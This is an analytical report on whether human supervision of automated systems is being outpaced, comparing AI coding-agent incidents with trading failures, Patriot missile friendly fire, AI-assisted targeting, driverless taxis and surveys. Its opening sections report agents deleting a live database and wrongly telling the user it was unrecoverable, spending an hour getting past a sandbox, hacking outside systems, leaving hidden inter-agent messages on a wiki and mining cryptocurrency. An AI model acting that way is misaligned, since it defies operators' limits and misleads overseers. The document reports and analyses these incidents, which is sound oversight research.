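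In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a network for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but nothing in the system enforced that instruction. The agent deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones, a limit set in advance.

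Amazon disputes how far its agent was to blame for a failure in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro decided to delete and recreate an environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region, and that human error caused it. It said the engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The accounts agree on most of the events but differ over whether to blame the agent for its choice or the people who made that choice possible. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

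An agent at OpenAI went unnoticed even though it acted slowly. OpenAI had told the agent, which was used internally, to post its results only on Slack, but the project's instructions called for posting them on a public GitHub page. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. This agent spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox and then published its work on GitHub.

OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking single actions is not enough for agents that work for hours, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a breach. It built monitoring that covers the whole series. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity.

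*An AI Agent Escaped Its Sandbox and Started Mining Bitcoin* describes ROME, an agent that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba were training. ROME used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and security tools unrelated to AI detected it before anyone monitoring the model did.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

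The importance of that tool is disputed. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and the only new element in the theft, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft resembles older ones in which criminals took over an employee's account. An agent with access to important systems gives criminals one more account to take over, and it may carry out a strange request that an employee would find suspicious. People planned the theft and chose the target, so it is better evidence about permissions than about agents acting on their own.

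### Is "rogue" the right word?

Many headlines called OpenAI's agents "rogue". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed its own malicious goals. Another expert in the same article called OpenAI "probably slightly reckless" for letting the agent get so far.

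Some commentators see the affair as an ordinary security failure. Tech Policy Press' *The real lesson of OpenAI’s rogue agent isn’t alignment* argues that companies need to work together to secure agents on the internet, as they did to build the internet. Dubach likewise stresses the tools, permissions and monitoring around the model.

Much evidence supports this view. OpenAI gave many agents the same login to the shared service, people had left valid Hugging Face passwords in public, and staff allowed a test to continue after an alert. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products, and those agents attacked systems outside the task less than a hundredth as often. Unclear instructions may also have contributed to a separate incident during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to OpenAI, nobody had told the agents how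 they were allowed to use the internet.

But permissions do not explain why the agents tried to break in. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during training because they sometimes earned a reward. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to treating such behaviour as a practical nuisance. He says a model shows the classic failure of alignment when it gets round its restrictions to finish a task in a way the user would not want. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last such warning.

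Limits set in advance are weaker against a persistent agent than against a trading program, because the people who set them have to anticipate a search for gaps as well as an accident. Knight's router repeated one mistake and would have stopped at the first working limit, but an agent that meets a limit may try hundreds of other routes, and 1,200 agents can share what they learn. In September a model found a gap in OpenAI's network even though the company had tightened it after July.

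### Speed, permissions or nobody looking

Most of these failures had more than one cause, and sorting them involves some judgement.

| Case | Was it too fast for people to stop? | Did the software have too much access? | Did people miss or misjudge a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, final plunge | Yes | Not the main problem | Not the main problem |
| Knight Capital | Only the first losses | Yes, no limit could stop its orders | Yes, for 89 minutes before trading began |
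| Hugging Face intrusion | No, it lasted days | Yes | Yes, for weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | No, it lasted hours | Yes, through a gap in the network | No, but the automatic stop failed |
| Replit | Probably, once the agent began to delete | Yes | No known warning |
| Amazon | Not clear | Yes, by Amazon's own account | Not clear |
| OpenAI's Slack agent | No, it took an hour | Yes, through a gap in the sandbox | Nobody stepped in during that hour |
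| Binance | Not during months of preparation | Probably | Not clear |

Speed explains less here than in trading. An agent can delete a database in an instant, but people had days to act in the most serious incident. Excessive access is the most common weakness, and companies can reduce it before they start an agent.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits the prediction that even slow digital work can outrun supervision. The tests met all three conditions for outrunning supervision: people reviewed few of the agents' actions, the harm came before anyone at OpenAI understood it, and the limits failed. OpenAI's response fits the rival view that institutions adapt. The company gave up almost two weeks of its most valuable work and built a faster way to stop its models, though it's too early to know whether the stricter rules will last under competition.

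### What companies disclose

These cases, like the trading failures, cannot show how often things go wrong, and most firms have no duty to publish incidents. METR's report is unusual in giving a rough total for the number of agents. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6 per cent of them joined the message board. But those agents faced an unusual test with many impossible tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how agents behave in an office.

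Companies also choose when to disclose these incidents. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that in June 2026 an agent made a backup while an outside administrator was deleting pages from a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had filled with messages to one another. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company kept quiet about this while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. TechSpot describes another case from June, in which an agent got past restrictions on an Australian health statistics site, but the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

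Even the best account of the July attack has gaps. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI left some matters undisclosed. METR could study only the questions and dates it had agreed with OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR had so much material that it relied on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to analyse most of it. It also admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, though it stands by its conclusions. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (The Decoder) reports that METR now wants independent investigators to be able to check how often similar behaviour occurred during training.

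OpenAI appears in many of these cases partly because it has published more than most companies. An expert quoted by Scientific American suspects that some other companies would have been less forthcoming. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's agents also left a test environment and hacked three organisations, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI.

The cases also come mostly from software and AI companies, where people use agents most and computers record what the agents do. A hospital or a council might take longer to notice a similar failure, and might never learn that an agent had caused it. A long list of incidents in software could therefore mean that supervision is weakest there, or only that people there notice more of its failures.

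## Comparison: physical systems that already act without step-by-step approval

In 1980, specialists on the New York Stock Exchange still completed every trade by hand, but the US Navy was already installing guns that could find and fire at targets by themselves. Anyone who argues that people will lose oversight of digital systems before physical ones has to account for these weapons.

### Why missile defences became automatic

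Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles that have got past its other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it searches for targets, evaluates them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without human help. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, writes that the Navy needed responses that "exceed human reaction times". A missile that appears 6 km away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 20 seconds. The gun can empty its magazine of 1,550 rounds in about 21 seconds. People supervise it mainly by deciding when to switch it on.

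The crew of Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system since 1984, can set it to fire only if an operator approves (semi-automatic mode) or to fire unless an operator stops it (automatic mode). In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on the system for more than 35 years, reports that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

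The Army changed its mind in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to intercept Iraqi ballistic missiles. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list flight times of three to seven minutes for two Iraqi missile types. Detecting the missile and flying an interceptor to meet it take up part of that time. Hawley thinks the process is too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step.

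### The friendly-fire deaths of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. Patriot's software classified the descending aircraft as a radar-seeking missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) says that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and launched the interceptor themselves. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. They also had no direct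 link to their headquarters because the equipment was still in transit from the United States. If they had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

Commanders then put the launchers on standby, apparently so that someone could check a target again before Patriot fired. In early April, radio interference made a false missile appear on a Patriot radar. The officer in charge ordered crews to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18. An Army inquiry blamed the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight.

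A person therefore had a chance to prevent the deaths of the Tornado's two crew members and the F-18's pilot. The people who shot down the Tornado had too little information to use that chance well, and the officer in the F-18 case did not know, or forgot, what the order would do.

Such errors were likely because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Operators also had to stay alert through long periods when nothing happened. Hawley quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned of these problems in 1992, and argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules.

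By the criterion used here, Patriot was arguably no longer effectively supervised in 2003, six years before the date given earlier for part of the US stock market. Crews had little time and examined targets poorly, and the software's limits were too loose. Its criteria covered radar-homing missiles from around the world, but the British inquiry thought they should have matched the threat from Iraq. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because the crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute in which it could have held its fire.

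The Air Force responded by reserving the authority to approve each Patriot launch. This put a person back in the loop, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical. Unlike a software product, which can still be useful if its release is delayed, a missile defence is useless if it waits too long.

Friendly fire still happens, but its causes are not always clear. Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15s on 1 March 2026, without killing anyone. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports that accounts differed over whether a Patriot or a fighter jet was responsible. The case therefore provides little evidence about automation.

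The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that must act fast to defend crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". It also excludes cyber capabilities, so autonomous hacking software doesn't need senior review under this directive. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office.

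### AI-assisted targeting and the Minab school strike

Speed does not explain the worst known failure involving AI in the 2026 Iran war. On 28 February, the war's first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

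US forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff select targets. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting, the site of the attacked Iranian primary school had once been classed as military. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Palantir's Maven system to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data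 or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

Headlines that blame AI alone go too far. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) also lists old imagery, staff cuts and a weakened office for protecting civilians as factors. It adds that the military relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person made the final decision, though this was his opinion and not the result of an inquiry.

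If Petraeus is right, the strike had a human in the loop, but formal approval may not have meant much at the pace of the campaign. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the targets around the clock, they could have spent about 29 minutes on each. Staff had probably examined many of the targets before the war, so this is only a rough guide to the attention each one got.

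The Minab error had also been in the records for about seven years. Someone could have caught it by comparing two databases, without having to react within seconds, so it resembles Knight Capital's unread emails more than the loss of the Tornado. Selecting targets has physical results, but it is largely office work done on computers, and it has the same problem of too many items for too few careful readers.

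A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A program with access to both databases could well have caught the mismatch at Minab, but staff who already expected software to find outdated information may now rely on it even more.

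### Drones and the Geneva decision

Most armed drones still need a person to choose the target. In Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the radio link, some drones can lock on to a target the pilot has selected and fly the last few hundred metres alone. The pilot may then be unable to cancel the attack.

Drones that choose their own targets seem to be rare. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say forces have used them in some conflicts but not widely. Their estimate is more credible because they want a ban or strict limits and have little reason to play down the problem. However, outsiders can rarely tell from a wreck whether a person or a program chose the target.

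Governments are preparing for wider use of autonomous weapons. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes plans for a new US command, which the Pentagon wants to begin operating by October 2027. On 21 November 2026, countries at UN talks in Geneva agreed to draft possible rules for autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so any one country can block a result.

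US stock exchanges introduced their first trading pauses for individual stocks five weeks after the Flash Crash. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but have not agreed on binding rules. No authority can impose a pause on every army the way the SEC can on every US exchange, and an army that accepts limits may face an enemy that does not.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nobody sits at the wheel or continuously monitors each car remotely.

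In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. When the software cannot resolve a situation, such as a closed lane, it sends a request to an assistant, who looks through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a route. The assistants do not steer, and the software can override their suggestions. Because they join by video after a request, they cannot prevent a crash that is two seconds away.

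During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm. So many asked at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood still and blocked traffic. As in the software company example, there were too few reviewers, but the cars waited for an answer instead of carrying on without one. Waiting was much safer than driving on, though it could have delayed an ambulance.

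Permits kept the early robotaxi fleets small. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, but California did not allow the company to charge for rides at all hours throughout San Francisco until August 2023. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles licenses the cars, and its Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service. Since 2021, federal regulators have also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, although they loosened some requirements in 2025.

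In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. No AI company has lost its right to operate in this way over an agent's mistake.

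Waymo's cars still meet situations that their designers did not foresee. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that such problems have continued as the service has spread to 15 US cities. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. The flaw affected the whole fleet, just as a flaw in an AI agent can affect every copy, but a single update could also reach every car.

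Driverless taxis meet two of the three conditions for outpacing human supervision, because people review few of their decisions and a crash can happen before anyone intervenes. Limits set in advance make up for much of this. The cars operate only in approved areas and are programmed to slow down or stop when the software's confidence is low. Waymo's own analysis of 127 million miles found about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The company chose the comparison, but outsiders can check part of the analysis because regulators hold many of the crash reports.

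### Factory and general-purpose robots

Factory robots have worked without step-by-step approval since the 1960s. Most repeat a fixed movement behind a fence, and opening the gate cuts their power. This simple limit is set in advance and works even if nobody understands the robot's software.

General-purpose robots, which have to handle unfamiliar objects and share space with people, remain well behind software agents. Mercedes-Benz has tried humanoid robots in its factories, but a robot can do well in a trial and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised. One that handled 1,000 parts a day and got 95 per cent right would fail 50 times, so somebody would have to stay nearby.

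Robots' skills could improve quickly as the AI models that control them get better, but the supply of robots has grown slowly. Factories worldwide have installed a little over half a million industrial robots a year since 2021, and that number has barely risen. Even if a laboratory perfected the software tomorrow, manufacturers would need years to build more robots than people could supervise.

### Speed against digital character

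The table compares these systems with two kinds of digital work. Its entries describe typical cases.

| System | Time before serious harm | Cost of one more | Can people undo the harm? | Whose permission it needs | Who notices a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading programs | Milliseconds to minutes | Very little | Rarely | A licensed broker or exchange | The firm, usually within seconds |
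| Coding agents | Minutes to months | Computing time | Often, but not after a data leak | Usually only the employer's | Sometimes nobody for months |
| Missile defence | Seconds to minutes | Millions of dollars | No | The armed forces' | The military, and sometimes the public |
| AI-assisted targeting | Minutes to years | Little for software, much for missiles | No | The armed forces' | Often disputed |
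| Driverless taxis | Seconds | A car and its sensors | Not injuries | State regulators' in California | Passengers, passers-by and regulators |
| General-purpose robots | Seconds | A new machine | Not injuries | Usually only the employer's, under safety law | Staff nearby |

Missile defence is the clearest evidence against the idea that oversight will be lost first in digital domains. Decades before AI agents existed, armed forces gave up approving each shot where an attack left no time for it, which supports the theory that speed matters most. The Minab strike counts against simple versions of both ideas. People had years to catch the fatal error and didn't, and although the strike was physical, the part of the process that failed was digital.

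Driverless taxis and robots support the view that human oversight will be lost first in digital domains, because physical fleets grow slowly. A company has to buy every car, persuade a regulator to allow it and operate it in front of witnesses. Waymo took more than 15 years to reach a fleet of 3,000, which gave regulators time to find out what went wrong while there were still few cars on the road. OpenAI, by contrast, launched tens of thousands of agents for one security test. Speed of action explains little of the difference, since a car can kill within a second or two, faster than most coding agents can do serious harm.

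These advantages are not permanent, and they depend on who owns the machines. An army needs no state permit for its drones and can hide their failures. Cheap drones also cost far less than taxis. They combine the short reaction times of missile defence with some of the ease of copying software, so they are the physical system most likely to be an exception to the pattern.

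## Surveys and forecasts: what experts expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

One official forecast about automated trading looked ahead to 2022 and can now be checked against what happened. It is *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012), published by the Government Office for Science as part of the British government's Foresight programme. More than 150 academics and other experts from over 20 countries worked on the report.

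### How the 2012 forecast fared

| Expectation in 2012 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The number of people carrying out orders on the spot would keep falling | CME closed most of its futures pits in 2015, and algorithms handled 92% of US share volume by 2019 | Probably right, though good job figures are scarce |
| People and programs would trade side by side for some time | In 2016–18 people still entered a quarter or more of the volume in most groups of CME futures | Right |
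| Programs designed by computers could replace those designed by people | Some firms let machine learning find trading rules, while others refused to use models they could not explain | Partly right |
| Buyers or sellers could briefly disappear | This happened in US government bonds in 2014 and sterling in 2016 | Right |
| Growing tolerance of sudden crashes could end in disaster | Sudden crashes continued, but none had done lasting damage to a whole market by 2022 | Not by 2022 |

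The experts predicted the direction correctly on most points, but their forecasts were easy to get right. They gave no probabilities and few numbers, and wording such as "could" and "for some time" made the forecasts hard to prove wrong. Some of the changes had also already begun. The number of traders had been falling for years, and buyers had disappeared in the Flash Crash of 2010.

They also missed the peak of high-frequency trading. The foreword describes the "relentless rise" of such trading, but by Tabb Group's estimates its share of US trading was already falling. A working paper with almost the same title, *The Future of Computer Trading in the Financial Markets*, made the bolder prediction that trading programs would learn "with little human involvement in their design". That describes some firms today, but people still approve the programs and set their limits.

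The Government Office for Science also assessed ten possible rules. It favoured circuit breakers and a coordinated policy on the smallest step by which a price can change, and it recommended precise, synchronised timestamps. The EU's MiFID II rules included versions of all three, but also several measures that the experts had called problematic. Under these measures, firms must tell regulators that they trade by algorithm, some market makers must be present for a minimum part of the day, and exchanges must limit how many orders a member sends for each completed trade.

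The experts may have been too pessimistic about some of these measures. They doubted that telling regulators about algorithms would do much to prevent instability, but Germany's rule on labelling orders, described earlier, seems to have helped in another way, by strengthening compliance officers inside trading firms.

In this case, experts predicted the technology better than they predicted how institutions would respond. Forecasting supervision requires predicting both, because software escapes supervision only if people fail to set adequate limits. One forecast is not enough to show how reliable such experts are in general.

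### What British financial firms let agents do

The best official survey of AI agents in a single sector is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), produced with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80 per cent already used agents and another 14 per cent planned to start within a year.

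| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within rules set beforehand | 46% |
| Act, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a firm can use several kinds of agent. The 2 per cent represents about two firms, so a third would have raised it by half. The 46 per cent matters more for supervision because agents in about 48 firms already carry out some actions within preset limits, and the safety of this depends on how good those limits are.

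The survey gives some reason to doubt that quality. DIGIT reports that 94 per cent of firms had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting.

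According to the same article, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. This almost certainly refers only to newer systems that interpret information and choose what to do, not to the ordinary trading algorithms that large firms use every day.

Firms do not expect to relax human oversight much within a year. At most 9 per cent expect to use agents for any one of the most sensitive tasks, such as carrying out trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. The use of agents for automated messages to customers is spreading faster, from 16 per cent of firms now to 34 per cent if all those with plans go ahead.

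The 2024 survey also gave a figure of 2 per cent, but it can't be compared directly with the 2026 figure to tell whether autonomy has increased. The 2024 figure is the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous, while the 2026 figure is the share of firms with broadly autonomous agents. Suppose 50 firms each have 20 uses of AI, and 2 per cent of the 1,000 uses are autonomous. Those 20 uses could all belong to one firm, which is 2 per cent of firms, or to 20 different firms, which is 40 per cent.

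Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that 55 per cent of firms' AI uses involved some automated decisions in 2024. About a quarter of these were semi-autonomous, meaning that the software made a range of decisions but needed human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones.

Survey results can depend heavily on how "autonomy" is defined. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, reported in June 2026 that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 per cent of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That implies about 58 per cent of all the firms had autonomous agents, compared with 2 per cent in the British survey. If "autonomy" includes acting within fixed rules, the fairer comparison is with the British figure of 46 per cent. The remaining difference could come from which firms were surveyed.

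Officials expect firms to delegate more to AI. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes a move from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, but says "we don't know how far this goes". In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market swings, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

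Bodkin and colleagues note that the 2026 revision of US guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank could read the exclusion as a reason to wait or as freedom to set its own rules.

### Supervision in other industries

The best official evidence on human review of AI across the British economy comes from a government survey first carried out in 2025. *AI Adoption Research* found that 84 per cent of businesses using AI had at least some human input into its outputs or decisions, or some human checking of them. This is a weak measure of how much people check, because a firm that checks one output in a hundred could give the same answer as a firm that checks them all. It also provides little evidence about agents, which were the least used AI technology in the survey, according to Technopolis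 Group, one of the two firms that carried it out.

Use of AI has grown since then. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) draws on interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. The share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16 to 32 per cent (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). The 84 per cent figure therefore describes the smaller group that adopted AI early. Later adopters may check more because they are cautious, or less because they have fewer people who understand AI.

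Business leaders expect modest changes from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

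If the executives are right, most firms will still have plenty of people who could check AI's work. But a small fall in total employment could hide a large fall among the staff who do the checking. The executives may also be poor judges of AI, since they used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

### How fast capability is growing

Forecasts with dates mostly concern what AI will be able to do. METR measures AI capability with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

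OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company said in its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, that it had met its earlier goal of an automated research "intern". If METR's trend continued until March 2028, the time horizon would be about 590 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks. This projection makes OpenAI's aim look less far-fetched. However, a company's goal is not an independent forecast, and long software tasks with checkable answers are only part of research.

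AI companies also say how much freedom they intend to give agents. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying the company is "pushing toward" a stage at which Claude starts most agents itself, and hundreds or thousands of them run at once while people monitor only exceptions. This is closer to a forecast about supervision than METR's trend is, though Cherny gives no date.

### Why capability is not permission

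A model with a time horizon of 27 hours fails half the tasks of that length. Few firms would let it make payments or release software without further checks. Even a model that succeeded 99 per cent of the time would need a login, a manager willing to accept the risk, and often the consent of a regulator or insurer. METR's tasks also have checkable answers, unlike much office work.

Systems can also be allowed to act without human approval long before they are broadly capable. Nobody approves a high-frequency trading program's orders, though the program could complete none of METR's tasks. In 2003, the Patriot system could fire a missile in automatic mode with software far less capable than today's AI. Each system had one narrow job that left little time for approval, and a forecast based only on capability would not have predicted that either would act without it.

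### The gap over one year

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. The table compares this growth with British financial firms' plans.

| Measure | Late 2026 | Late 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software task that the best public model completes half the time | 27 hours | 272 hours | 10 times |
| Firms using agents for automated messages to customers | 16% | 34% | 2.1 times |
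| Firms using any AI agents | 80% | 94% | 1.2 times |

This assumes that METR's trend continues and that every firm carries out its plans on time. The trend could easily be slower. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 implies a doubling every 4.2 months, which would multiply the horizon by about seven in a year. That estimate is rough, because METR introduced harder tasks between those dates. The comparison also assumes that progress in software is some guide to progress in financial work.

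The rows measure different things, so the gap between ten and two should not be taken literally. A share of firms cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the length of a task has no upper limit. The share of firms also doesn't measure how much each firm delegates, since a bank that goes from ten agents to 10,000 still counts as one firm.

Autonomy can also grow without any change in a firm's rules. Suppose a reviewer spends 30 minutes checking each finished task before approving it. That allows 67 seconds of review per hour of work for a task worth 27 hours of skilled work, and less than 7 seconds for one worth 272 hours. The firm still requires human approval for every result, so a survey would record no change in the agent's autonomy.

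The gap is much smaller at AI laboratories. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that Claude leads under human supervision grew from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months. Financial firms' caution is therefore a poor guide to how quickly companies that build agents will delegate their own work.

### What a clear forecast question would need

None of these surveys and forecasts includes a prediction of which sector will lose human supervision first. The closest is a warning from Bodkin and colleagues that AI could produce more output than people can oversee long before experts become unable to understand it. Their warning is about AI research and includes no date or probability.

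A useful question would have to be less vague than the 2012 report and exclude older automation, since high-frequency trading and Patriot would otherwise have settled it already. One version would be "In which of these ten sectors will AI agents first outrun supervision before the end of 2030?", with "none" as a possible answer. The thresholds below are examples.

| Part of the question | Possible rule |
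|---|---|
| Actions that count | Payments, software releases, deletions and messages sent outside the firm |
| Review coverage | People examine fewer than 5% of these actions within an hour |
| Intervention time | In unannounced drills, staff take longer to stop an agent than a realistic fault would take to cause serious harm |
| Limits set in advance | In a safe copy of the system, the limits fail to keep the harm from a planted fault below a fixed amount |
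| Sector | At least a quarter of a random sample of firms meet all three conditions |
| Judge | One independent body runs the same tests in every sector and publishes the results twice a year |

The tests must be the same in every sector. Otherwise software development might be judged to have lost oversight first only because it has the best records. Forecasters also need to know beforehand how a sector will be judged if too few of its firms take part. The judge could treat that sector as unresolved, but firms with poor supervision have the most reason to refuse.

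The samples would have to be large, because otherwise chance could easily decide which sector crossed the threshold first. If 10 of 40 firms in a sector met the conditions, the true share could plausibly lie between about 12 and 39 per cent. With 400 firms and the same proportion meeting the conditions, the range would shrink to roughly 21 to 29 per cent. Testing 400 firms in each of ten sectors twice a year would require funding for 8,000 inspections a year.

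Exact rules can also miss what people care about. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One objected to setting precise danger lines for it, arguing that more concrete lines have less to do with the abstract risk behind them. A firm could pass the 5 per cent test here by asking staff to click through thousands of approvals. To prevent this, the judge could plant errors among the actions and count the firm's reviews only if its reviewers usually caught them.

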